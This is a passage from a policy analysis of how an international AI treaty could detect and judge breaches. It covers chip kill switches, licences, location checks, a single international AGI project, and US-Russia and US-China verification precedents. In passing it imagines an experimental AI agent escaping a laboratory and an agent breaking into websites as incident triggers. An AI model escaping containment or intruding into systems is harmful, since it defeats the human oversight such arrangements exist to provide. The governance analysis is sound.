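Licences raise the same question, and the answer depends on how many parties must approve each one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. A chip would then stop only if all of them refused, so an ally could protect a state that had cheated. Scher and colleagues, in their notes on withdrawal, mention licences that need approval from multiple parties. If every one of those parties had to approve, a single refusal would stop the chip, so a rival could shut down chips in a state that had complied.

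The same notes mention mutual kill switches, which would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's large clusters. The coalition draft adopts neither idea, but its Article VII lets the executive council remotely disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". This resembles the IAEA's "not able to verify" ground, but adds a response. Because the council decides by consensus, neither great power could lose its chips this way without agreeing to it, though every other party could.

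A kill switch would get around that veto, since either power could use it alone. But either could also use it during a trade dispute or at the start of a war, and the damage would be permanent.

| Design | Who sets the rules and thresholds? | Who can stop a chip? | Who hears an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification-based agreement (Aarne and Petrie) | Participating states | No one, through the device | No one |
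| Ruleset-based agreement (Aarne and Petrie) | All approvers together | The approvers, through the rules they sign | No one |
| Licence from any one major state (Aarne and Petrie) | The licensing states | All the licensing states, if they all refuse | No one |
| Article VII of the coalition draft (Scher and colleagues) | The technical body, subject to the council's veto | The executive council | No one |
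| Mutual kill switches (Scher and colleagues) | Not specified | The United States or China, against the other | No one |
| Licence from multiple parties (Scher and colleagues) | Not specified | Parties that withhold approval | No one |

The lack of an appeals process is a serious gap, because an operator whose chips stopped by mistake could complain only to the people who controlled them. A treaty could create a small panel that could issue a temporary licence while it investigated. A one-day licence would be fairly safe for Arland, whose 4,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed could complete only about 14% of a training run at the $10^{24}$ cap in that time. A hall with 100,000 of the same chips could complete the whole run in seven hours, so its temporary licence should cover only the use of existing models. States would also have to agree on who sat on the panel, which would raise the same dispute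 as choosing the members of a council.

### A hundred false alarms a month

Suppose that 10 million AI chips have reporting devices, and that each month one device in 100,000 raises a false alarm. Both numbers are invented.

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 100 \text{ false alarms a month}$$

That is about three false alarms a day, even if every state follows the rules. If one real violation a month also set off an alarm, about 1% of alarms would be real. If each false alarm took three inspectors one week to resolve, the agency would need about 70 inspectors for this work alone.

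Automatic shutdowns would make false alarms more disruptive. If the chips were in 2,500 halls the size of Arland's, and each alarm closed a whole hall, false alarms would close nearly 4% of the world's halls every month.

The staff could do much better by looking for clusters of alarms. A large prohibited run uses thousands of chips, so it should set off many alarms in one place, while random faults are scattered. A hall of 4,000 chips would have a false alarm about once every two years. Across all 2,500 halls, three false alarms in one hall in the same month would happen only about once every three years. A treaty could therefore require a human check after one alarm and an automatic stop only after several.

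A bad software update would defeat this method, because it could set off every device in a hall at once and look just like a prohibited run. The agency could catch some bad updates by testing them on a small share of devices first, but different states would then be under different rules for a while.

A device that rival blocs can both trust may also make more errors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two mutually suspicious blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then exploit a hidden flaw in its own processor. But a fault in either processor would stop the chip, which at the invented error rate would cause about 200 false stops a month.

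### Hospitals, armies and faulty chips

A hospital that uses AI to read scans may rent computing power from a data centre, where another customer's work could trigger a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie propose that a device whose rules had expired could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" instead of locking down. These baseline rules would always allow computing on small clusters, and perhaps jobs that the authorities had already approved, such as running a model known to be safe. The hospital could then keep reading scans while work on new frontier models stopped.

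The authors compare these minimum permissions to a bill of rights but expect them to be very hard to build into early devices. As another option, they discuss separating the chips used for AI research from those that run finished systems, and applying the approvers' veto only to the research chips. That would suit hospitals well, provided nobody could use the exempt chips for training.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests subsidising the first governed chips in public services, including national health systems, where the benefits would be easy to see. This is reasonable for chips that only report, but a hospital is one of the worst places to learn how often chips that can shut down do so by mistake.

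Aarne and Petrie imagine a military data centre with no outside network connection, which releases only short signed statements that it has complied. The coalition draft similarly suggests that sensitive facilities might have more automated verification and less access for foreign inspectors. Governments would understandably prefer this, but verification would then rely most on devices in the places where it is hardest to send someone to check a false alarm. If a fault disabled the chips in an air-defence system during a crisis, the government might mistake it for an attack. For military systems, a device that only reports seems much more realistic than one that lets another country switch the system off.

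None of the hardware proposals settles whether a fault counts as a breach. Article VII of the coalition draft would let the council disable chips whose faults prevented verification, without finding non-compliance. That might be tolerable if the chips came back on after a repair, but a state could not recover from the mistaken use of a permanent kill switch.

A treaty could make hiding a fault a breach without treating the fault itself as one. Aarne and Petrie suggest some useful duties: devices would log when their owners switched them on and off, inspectors would ask about any gaps, and failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction. A state that ignored these duties would have broken a specific rule, much as Iran did when it failed to cooperate with the IAEA.

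The software could also make the opposite mistake and allow a prohibited run. The operator would then argue that the run was lawful because the device had allowed it. To prevent this, the treaty should specify that its text prevails over the software, but someone would again have to interpret that text.

### What existed by late 2026

By late 2026 the most advanced function in commercial use was the location check. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server in a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

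Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company announced it would require some specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use it, so that the US Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where.

Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected that prohibited users had obtained them (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026 (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*), and several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill.

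The bill would locate chips but not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, but Nvidia did not confirm this. An industry association, however, had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster also planned a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have operating licences and verify them before connecting.

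These are American export controls, so an American company would collect much of the evidence and the US government would decide what to do about it. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a back door into secure systems, which Nvidia denies (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). Even if the denial is true, the same tool would be hard to use in a treaty. Aarne and Petrie propose that states jointly review an existing design or develop a new one, with each side justifying its choices.

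The functions that a treaty needs most are further from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies software-based location checks as a near-term option, but places hardware off-switches and on-chip metering at the research stage. Governments could already use compute licences for reporting, but making a chip enforce its own licence needs more research.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* is more optimistic about the technology and argues that the main obstacle is getting chipmakers to adopt it. That may be right for location checks, but it is less convincing for devices that have to withstand a determined government. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues expected those devices to take another two to five years to develop, plus the time to make new chips or retrofit old ones. They thought retrofitting might take one or two years if someone was already tracking the chips.

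### AI agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes leaving the judgment to AI agents, systems that take instructions in ordinary language and carry them out with little supervision. A state would deploy agents that follow its orders but refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty. If Arland's ministry told such an agent to book chips for a run above the cap, the agent would refuse. Other states might then monitor Arland less intrusively, because they could rely on how it had built its agents.

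A numerical cap is easier to apply than a word like "dramatic". For Arland's medical-imaging method, an agent would have to decide whether a 30% saving in computing counted as dramatic under the coalition draft. The article considers having agents apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or giving a treaty its own rules of interpretation and a body to settle disputes. This goes further than the hardware proposals. But agents would still interpret the treaty first, and agents from two countries could read the same clause differently while each government believed it was complying.

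The article also argues that an agent's actions should legally count as actions of the state that deployed it, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Arland could not then escape blame by saying that its agent had misunderstood the treaty. But if the agent correctly refused an order, the refusal would not be a finding against Arland, and other states might never hear about it.

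The proposal focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later, although companies do much of the frontier training. A government could also give the task to people instead of agents. Other states would need proof that Arland was using treaty-following agents, so they would still have to verify what runs on its chips.

It is also uncertain whether developers could build agents that reliably behave this way. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of research could probably get the AI systems of that time to refuse to violate international agreements. They warned that this might be extremely difficult for more capable systems, much like the general problem of making AI follow human intentions. Many supporters of an AI treaty want one because they think nobody has solved that problem.

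## What counts as a breach when one international project alone may build frontier AI?

Some people who doubt that anyone can yet control very capable AI want governments to move all frontier development into one international project and forbid it everywhere else. A company or state that trained its own frontier model would then be in breach, whatever it planned to do with the model. American officials proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946.

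### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

The US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make bomb material. Countries and private groups could run small research reactors under licence, using fuel leased from the Authority and treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

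*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine was really for. If only the proposed international Authority could mine it, any other uranium mine would be a breach, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

The same staff would do both development and inspection. This was expected to attract better people than a police force would, and to let the Authority design plants that were easy to audit. The proposal conceded that a state could hide a single illegal operation, but said a whole secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to conceal.

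They deliberately left out enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, added it when he presented his version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) lists five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
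- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

Baruch wanted punishment to be swift, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. He estimated that a state seizing one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

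He did not say who would decide that a violation had happened. His draft of December 1946 survives in a cable to Moscow from the Soviet delegate, Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. It required the Authority to report serious violations to the parties and the Security Council at once. It allowed a judicial or other procedure for establishing a violation and left the details to the future treaty.

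### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko objected mainly to the order of events in Baruch's plan, under which the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. He wanted a treaty banning the weapons first, with the details of control to follow. In a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he accused the United States of trying to preserve its monopoly. The usual reply, repeated in a later General Assembly debate recorded by the United Nations, was that the Soviet plan had no effective way to enforce its ban.

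He also objected to international ownership. In March 1947 he argued that unlimited control by the Authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. Another Soviet diplomat, Andrei Vyshinsky, later warned that the control body could paralyse the development of many countries.

Gromyko agreed that violators should be punished, but he wanted the Security Council to decide on sanctions under its normal rules, including the veto. He complained that removing the veto assumed from the start that the great powers might be the ones to cheat. That assumption was reasonable, since they were the states most able to build a bomb. Other delegates also disliked the clause, and Time reported that they privately called it "unrealistic".

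Gromyko accepted that the control body could make some decisions about inspection by majority vote. On paper, the Soviet Union offered to give up its veto over at least part of the fact-finding but keep its veto over the response. Under the coalition draft, the United States and China would give up less than that, because either can veto a challenge inspection.

The Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption. Better drafting probably would not have helped. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up and had known that Truman would not give up America's bombs either.

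The talks are therefore weak evidence against international ownership itself. They are better evidence of a problem with the order of steps, because the leading country asked others to stop while it kept its advantage for an unspecified time. An AI project would face the same objection if American companies kept their best models until the project was running. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports another criticism, that there is no consensus on AI risk to match the world's united response to the bombing of Hiroshima. If so, the prospects for an AI agreement are even worse, since that response did not produce an agreement either.

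### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make the AI proposal closest to the 1946 plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train models above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at $10^{24}$ FLOP. Other developers could still build narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection.

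Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs. According to the 2023 paper, this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. Members would check each other's enforcement and later build a directory of chips. They would also restrict chip exports to countries that did not join or did not comply. In his own treaty, Miotti describes the plan as an organisation that could oversee a moratorium, but in the 2023 paper member states do the checking.

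No one, including MAGIC, has the job of deciding whether a member has failed to comply. If one government claimed that Arland had allowed a prohibited run, and Arland denied it, every other member would have to decide for itself whether to believe the claim before cutting off chips. Hausenloy and his co-authors say they leave aside the rules needed to enforce the ban, so it would be unfair to read the paper as a finished treaty. Still, members cannot apply export controls to "non-compliant" states until somebody decides which states those are.

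Miotti also proposed the consortium with Akash Wasil in *Taking control* (2023). Under this proposal, innovation would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe and beneficial. The two groups might well disagree, and the proposal does not specify which would prevail.

### Later plans

*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a longer programme. It would first try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and only then develop transformative AI under human control. The institutions include a commission, a joint laboratory called GUARD and a tribunal. This division suggests that the commission would watch for development outside GUARD and the tribunal would rule on it.

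In an emergency, a computing provider or developer would have to shut a model down. A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path* worried that companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money, and suggested giving a regulator control of the shutdown and letting companies sue for damages if it was needless. That would at least give operators a hearing afterwards, which the proposals for automatic enforcement by chips do not.

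The Canadian proposal for a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* separates the jobs more clearly, so its monitoring agency would not have to inspect its own work. A protocol could allow only a joint laboratory to develop "very high-risk" AI, and prohibit the most extreme systems until adequate safeguards existed. It could also create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor states, and an adjudication mechanism for disputes.

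A blueprint from the Future of Life Institute (2024) instead makes a single agency responsible for regulation and a moratorium as well as the coordinated development of artificial general intelligence.

Other proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. CERN's members share a machine that most of them could not afford to build alone, but no treaty forbids other countries from building a bigger one. If a "CERN for AI" came without a ban, developing frontier AI outside the project would remain lawful and so would not be a breach. The project might produce useful safety research, but it could not stop a race to build frontier AI.

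Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, is a model for sharing control. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with a majority. The US government might be more willing to accept an AI project on these terms. But if a small member accused the project of misconduct, the state that had paid for most of the project could outvote that member.

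Governments and researchers are still interested in joint projects. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, backed a proposal for a €100 billion "CERN for AI". Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an inspection agency and a chip agreement with a US-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI. Outside inspectors could in principle examine the partnership, but China would be unlikely to stop its own frontier work while a rival bloc continued. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the MAGIC proposal in *Taking control* alongside work on a "CERN for AI".

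| Plan | Who detects outside development | Who rules on it | Who acts | Who can rule against the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal Authority | The Authority's staff | Not specified | Not specified | Perhaps the Security Council, as overseer |
| Baruch's version | The Authority | Left to the treaty | The Security Council, with no veto to protect violators | Not specified |
| MAGIC | Cloud companies and member states | No one | Member states, through export controls | No one |
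| ControlAI's plan | Probably the commission | Probably the tribunal | Computing providers and developers, in an emergency | Possibly the tribunal |
| Canadian framework convention | The monitoring agency | The adjudication mechanism | Probably the council | Possibly the adjudication mechanism |
| CERN-style or Intelsat-style project without a ban | No one, as it is lawful | No one | No one | Its member states |

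### Does a monopoly make a breach easier to find?

A monopoly is simpler to police than licensing because any frontier training run outside the project is illegal. Under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, companies can train frontier models if a national regulator approves, so someone has to judge whether their plans are safe enough. A treaty that caps training for everyone has the same advantage as a monopoly, because a run above the cap breaks the rules whatever its purpose.

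The bigger problem is that MAGIC would make it illegal to train a large model but not to own the chips. Owners could use their chips for other work, so inspectors would have to find out whether a lawful data centre was doing something unlawful. The 1946 plan was meant to avoid that task by making it illegal for anyone but the Authority to own a uranium mine.

To copy their solution, the project would have to own the chips. At $3.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day for each H100, the smallest cluster that could finish a prohibited run within a year is

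$$N = \frac{10^{24}}{3.4 \times 10^{19} \times 365} \approx 80$$

The project would have to take over every cluster of more than about 80 H100s, including many owned by universities and ordinary companies. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the equivalent threshold would be about 27 H100s a year later. States that objected to international ownership of uranium mines would probably object even more to this takeover.

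Relying on cloud companies is much less intrusive, but it leaves gaps. A developer that owns its data centre, or a defence ministry, has no outside provider to block its work. A customer could also divide a run of $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP equally among three cloud companies, each of which would see only $4 \times 10^{23}$. To catch this, the companies would have to share customer records with each other or with an agency.

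A monopoly would also make breaches easier to recognise. Baruch thought the Authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognise misuse, and the same is probably true of AI. A project with the best researchers would know how much computing a dangerous model needed, and could propose lowering the threshold in time. If most frontier researchers worked for the project, the sudden move of several to Arland might also serve as a warning, and other governments would have good reason to ask why they had left.

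A ban on training would not catch someone who stole a finished model, because a thief does not need to train anything. Baruch's list covered illegal possession of bomb material as well as illegal production. MAGIC aims to stop advanced models from spreading, but its only specific prohibition is on training. Miotti's treaty is better here because it bans the possession, transfer and use of systems above its cap. But developers had trained at least 50 models above $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, so a ban on possession would put many states in breach on its first day unless it gave them time to hand over or delete the models.

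### When the project breaks its own rules

MAGIC is supposed to start with models about as capable as existing ones, show that they are safe, and only then build more capable ones. If it cannot prove that a model is safe, it must stop. Suppose its managers start the next training run without that proof.

An engineer who noticed a breach would have few places to report it. MAGIC's staff would sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by imprisonment, and the proposal does not create an outside office to hear complaints. Miotti's treaty would protect whistleblowers who report to the state where the work is happening or to a "trusted international agency". But the treaty's agency would do its own research on powerful AI, so the engineer might have to report her managers to the agency they run. That agency could also lift the training cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence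 safely, and it would judge that evidence itself despite its strong interest in the outcome.

None of the Baruch Plan's five violations covered misconduct by the Authority either. A government that cut the power to one of the Authority's plants because it believed the plant was unsafe could have been guilty of wilful interference.

In its chapter on organisation, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, could supervise the Authority much as congressional committees and the budget office supervise American agencies. Such committees can demand answers and withhold money, which would matter to an AI project that needed billions of dollars' worth of chips. But they work slowly, and a permanent member of the Security Council that benefited from the project might veto action against it.

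Supporters of a single project can reply that it would have less reason than a company to cut corners. Miotti and Wasil argue that, with a worldwide cap in place, researchers could study dangerous systems without being drawn into a race. This is a strong argument as long as the cap works. But if the project's managers suspected that a state was secretly building a rival, they would feel pressure to hurry again. Other governments might not be able to tell whether the suspicion was justified or an excuse.

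Hausenloy and colleagues also point out that a few companies now develop frontier AI in private, so even an imperfect international body would give other countries more say. They add that an auditing body similar to the IAEA could work alongside MAGIC. Such a body seems essential, and its auditors would need the authority to issue rulings as well as reports.

Finding competent auditors would be hard. Hausenloy and his co-authors concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a centralised one. Such groups would also provide people able to spot the project's mistakes. Once every other frontier laboratory had closed, almost everyone with recent experience of frontier models would work for the project or be bound by its secrecy rules. The reasons given in 1946 for combining development with inspection were good when the aim was to catch outsiders,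 but they do not apply when the project itself is under suspicion.

Rival states could jointly develop some of the tools for checking the project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government running such a project could collaborate with other countries on verification technology. It cites a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to test ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions. Tools built by both sides would give a court evidence that did not depend entirely on the project's own reports.

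A treaty could build on the Canadian proposal by giving its adjudication body its own technical staff, direct access to the project's records, and the power to pause a training run while it heard a case. Employees and member states should both be able to bring complaints. A mistaken complaint might delay the project by a few weeks, but that would be tolerable because the project would have no lawful competitor.

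### When the host state takes over

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report did not expect UN guards to stop a country from seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. It proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized its share, the others would have similar facilities of their own. It also proposed keeping stocks of bomb material small. It estimated that a state would need at least a year after a seizure to produce enough weapons to affect a war, giving other states time to prepare.

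MAGIC takes nearly the opposite approach, favoring a single, highly secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore. A state that took control of that site would have the world's only lawful frontier models and the chips to run them. Other countries would not have a year of warning, because a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy across a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the state could start using it the same day.

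An open seizure would be easy to prove. A government that quietly recruited a technician to copy the model would be much harder to catch, even though MAGIC would disconnect its systems from the internet, vet its staff and divide the work between separate teams. Most of the evidence would have to come from the project itself, and its managers might not want to admit that their security had failed. Export controls would do little, because the host would already have the project's chips, so members would be left with wider sanctions or force.

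As an alternative, Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which they acknowledge would involve trade-offs for security and control. The network would restore some of the balance the 1946 authors wanted, since no host would have the only copy of a model. But every extra site would give another government the chance to steal a copy. Balance is also less reassuring for AI than it was for bombs, because if a stolen model escaped its new owner's control, having their own copies would not make other countries safer.

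The members could instead encrypt each model and divide the key between several states, so that the host could not start a model alone if it seized the building. This would protect models that were switched off, but a model in use has to be decrypted inside the chips. The members would therefore also need tamper-proof hardware, which Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 was still two to five years away.

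## Could the United States and China judge each other without an agency?

For more than fifty years the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked each other's nuclear forces without an international agency. Each side gathered its own evidence and decided for itself whether the other had complied, and they argued about the results mostly in private. The United States and China could try the same for AI, and neither would risk being outvoted by an international council. The American and Russian record suggests that this would be a good way to resolve misunderstandings but a poor way to deal with deliberate cheating.

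### Two governments and a joint commission

The first agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites and other national technical means, and forbade each side to interfere with the other's. Under later treaties, the two sides also exchanged data and received each other's inspectors. A government with doubts could raise them in a joint commission, where diplomats and technical specialists from both sides met in private. The commission had no neutral chair and could act only if both sides agreed, so it could not find either side non-compliant. When talks failed, each government decided for itself what had happened and what to do about it.

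Privacy helped because it let a government change its behaviour without admitting a breach. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos were blocking its satellites' view. The United States maintained that the shelters were lawful, but it eventually made them smaller.

The two sides could also agree on methods for checking compliance. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the longer-range SS-25, whose canister might have hidden an SS-20. Inspectors used neutron detectors to tell them apart, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. An AI commission could similarly agree on how to rerun a training job or how to count 8-bit operations.

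### Five years of argument over one missile

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and complained that the United States had not given enough detail to identify the missile. The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which had not met since 2003, held sessions in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not settle the matter. Late in 2017 the United States publicly gave the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was legal.

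Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the accusation in November 2018. He said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and it allowed short flights from a mobile launcher. Only someone who knew that both tests had used the same missile could see the breach.

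In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister near Moscow and gave the maximum range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not prove the missile's range. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had no right to inspect for better evidence. It suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Russia had complaints too, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, and nobody ruled on those either.

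A dispute over a prohibited training run could look much like this. Owning a large data centre and buying chips for it are lawful, so an accuser might have to infer from several lawful-looking facts that the operator had exceeded the cap. The accused could then offer a tour of the building, but like the display near Moscow, it would prove little.

### When one side stops coming

New START, in force from 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. This routine probably prevented many accusations, but some technical questions remained unresolved. From 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers so that they no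 longer counted under the treaty.

Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission was due to meet in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the session the day before.

On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it had refused the inspections and the meeting. The department did not find that Russia had exceeded the cap, though without inspections it could not confirm that Russia had stayed below it. Like the IAEA's 2025 finding against Iran, the accusation was based on a failure to cooperate, but it came from the other party to the dispute, and Russia rejected it. Three weeks later Vladimir Putin suspended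 Russia's participation but promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld some of its own data in response. The treaty expired in February 2026 without another inspection.

A commission that needs both governments present cannot deal with one that stays away. Even when both attend, it may be too slow for AI. New START's commission normally met twice a year, and a large data centre could finish many prohibited training runs between meetings.

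### What a shared technical body would change

In the coalition draft, Scher and colleagues keep much of this model but add a technical body that shares all its evidence with both governments. American and Chinese officials would see the same chip counts, job logs and inspection reports. An accused government would find it harder to complain, as Russia did in 2014, that it had not been told what it was accused of.

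Unlike New START, the technical body would have its own staff, so it could also keep working during a quarrel. If Chinese officials walked out of a council meeting, the staff could go on checking American and Chinese data centres as long as both governments still let them in.

The arrangement helps less with hidden sites, because the sharing rule that could expose whistleblowers would also discourage governments from handing over intelligence. If the United States intercepted a message about a secret data centre in Sichuan, it would probably withhold the message, as it did details about the 9M729. The shared file would then lack the evidence for the most serious accusation.

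Drafters could make the technical body more useful by having its specialists list which facts both powers accept and which they dispute. The list might show, for example, that both accept that a data hall drew full power for three weeks but disagree about what it was computing. The list would fall short of a finding, so the two powers might agree to exempt it from their vetoes.

### What Washington and Beijing had set up by late 2026

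The two governments have agreed on much less than this. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap. In November 2024 the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

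Alarm in Washington and Beijing over Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, helped revive the talks in 2026. The first AI dialogue took place that September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's version has the same two commitments but calls the subject artificial intelligence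 rather than super intelligence (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

Neither commitment limits what either country may build. As the two governments have described them, the commitments also include no complaints procedure, no rules on evidence and no one to decide whether a country has broken them.

| | INF Treaty | New START | Coalition draft | US-China arrangements of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Ban on a class of missiles | Caps on warheads and launchers | Caps on training, and limits on research | No published limit on AI development |
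| Who collects evidence | Each side | Each side | Each side and a technical body | Not specified |
| Where complaints go | Joint commission | Joint commission | Executive council | Not specified |
| Who can make a finding binding on both | No one | No one | The council, if both powers agree | No one |

The incident channel was also unfinished. The White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

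Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

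A government that sends an alert is mainly reporting trouble with its own country's systems rather than complaining about another state, but the alert could still become evidence. If China warned that an experimental agent had escaped from a laboratory, it would also reveal that someone there had built the agent. Under a treaty with a training cap, a government might stay silent rather than incriminate itself. The drafters could rule out punishment for the alert itself while leaving other states free to investigate the training run behind it.

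Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A state could break such a promise, but no written statement from the talks included it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). China's own account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The Czech article also asks whether an officer could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

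The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models. Abiri proposes in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If they agreed on such duties, they would need a way to decide whether each country was enforcing them.

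Military talks are the closest thing the two countries have to a joint commission. Under a 1998 agreement, their officers discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, and a working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries were also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreement within the US administration had slowed progress.

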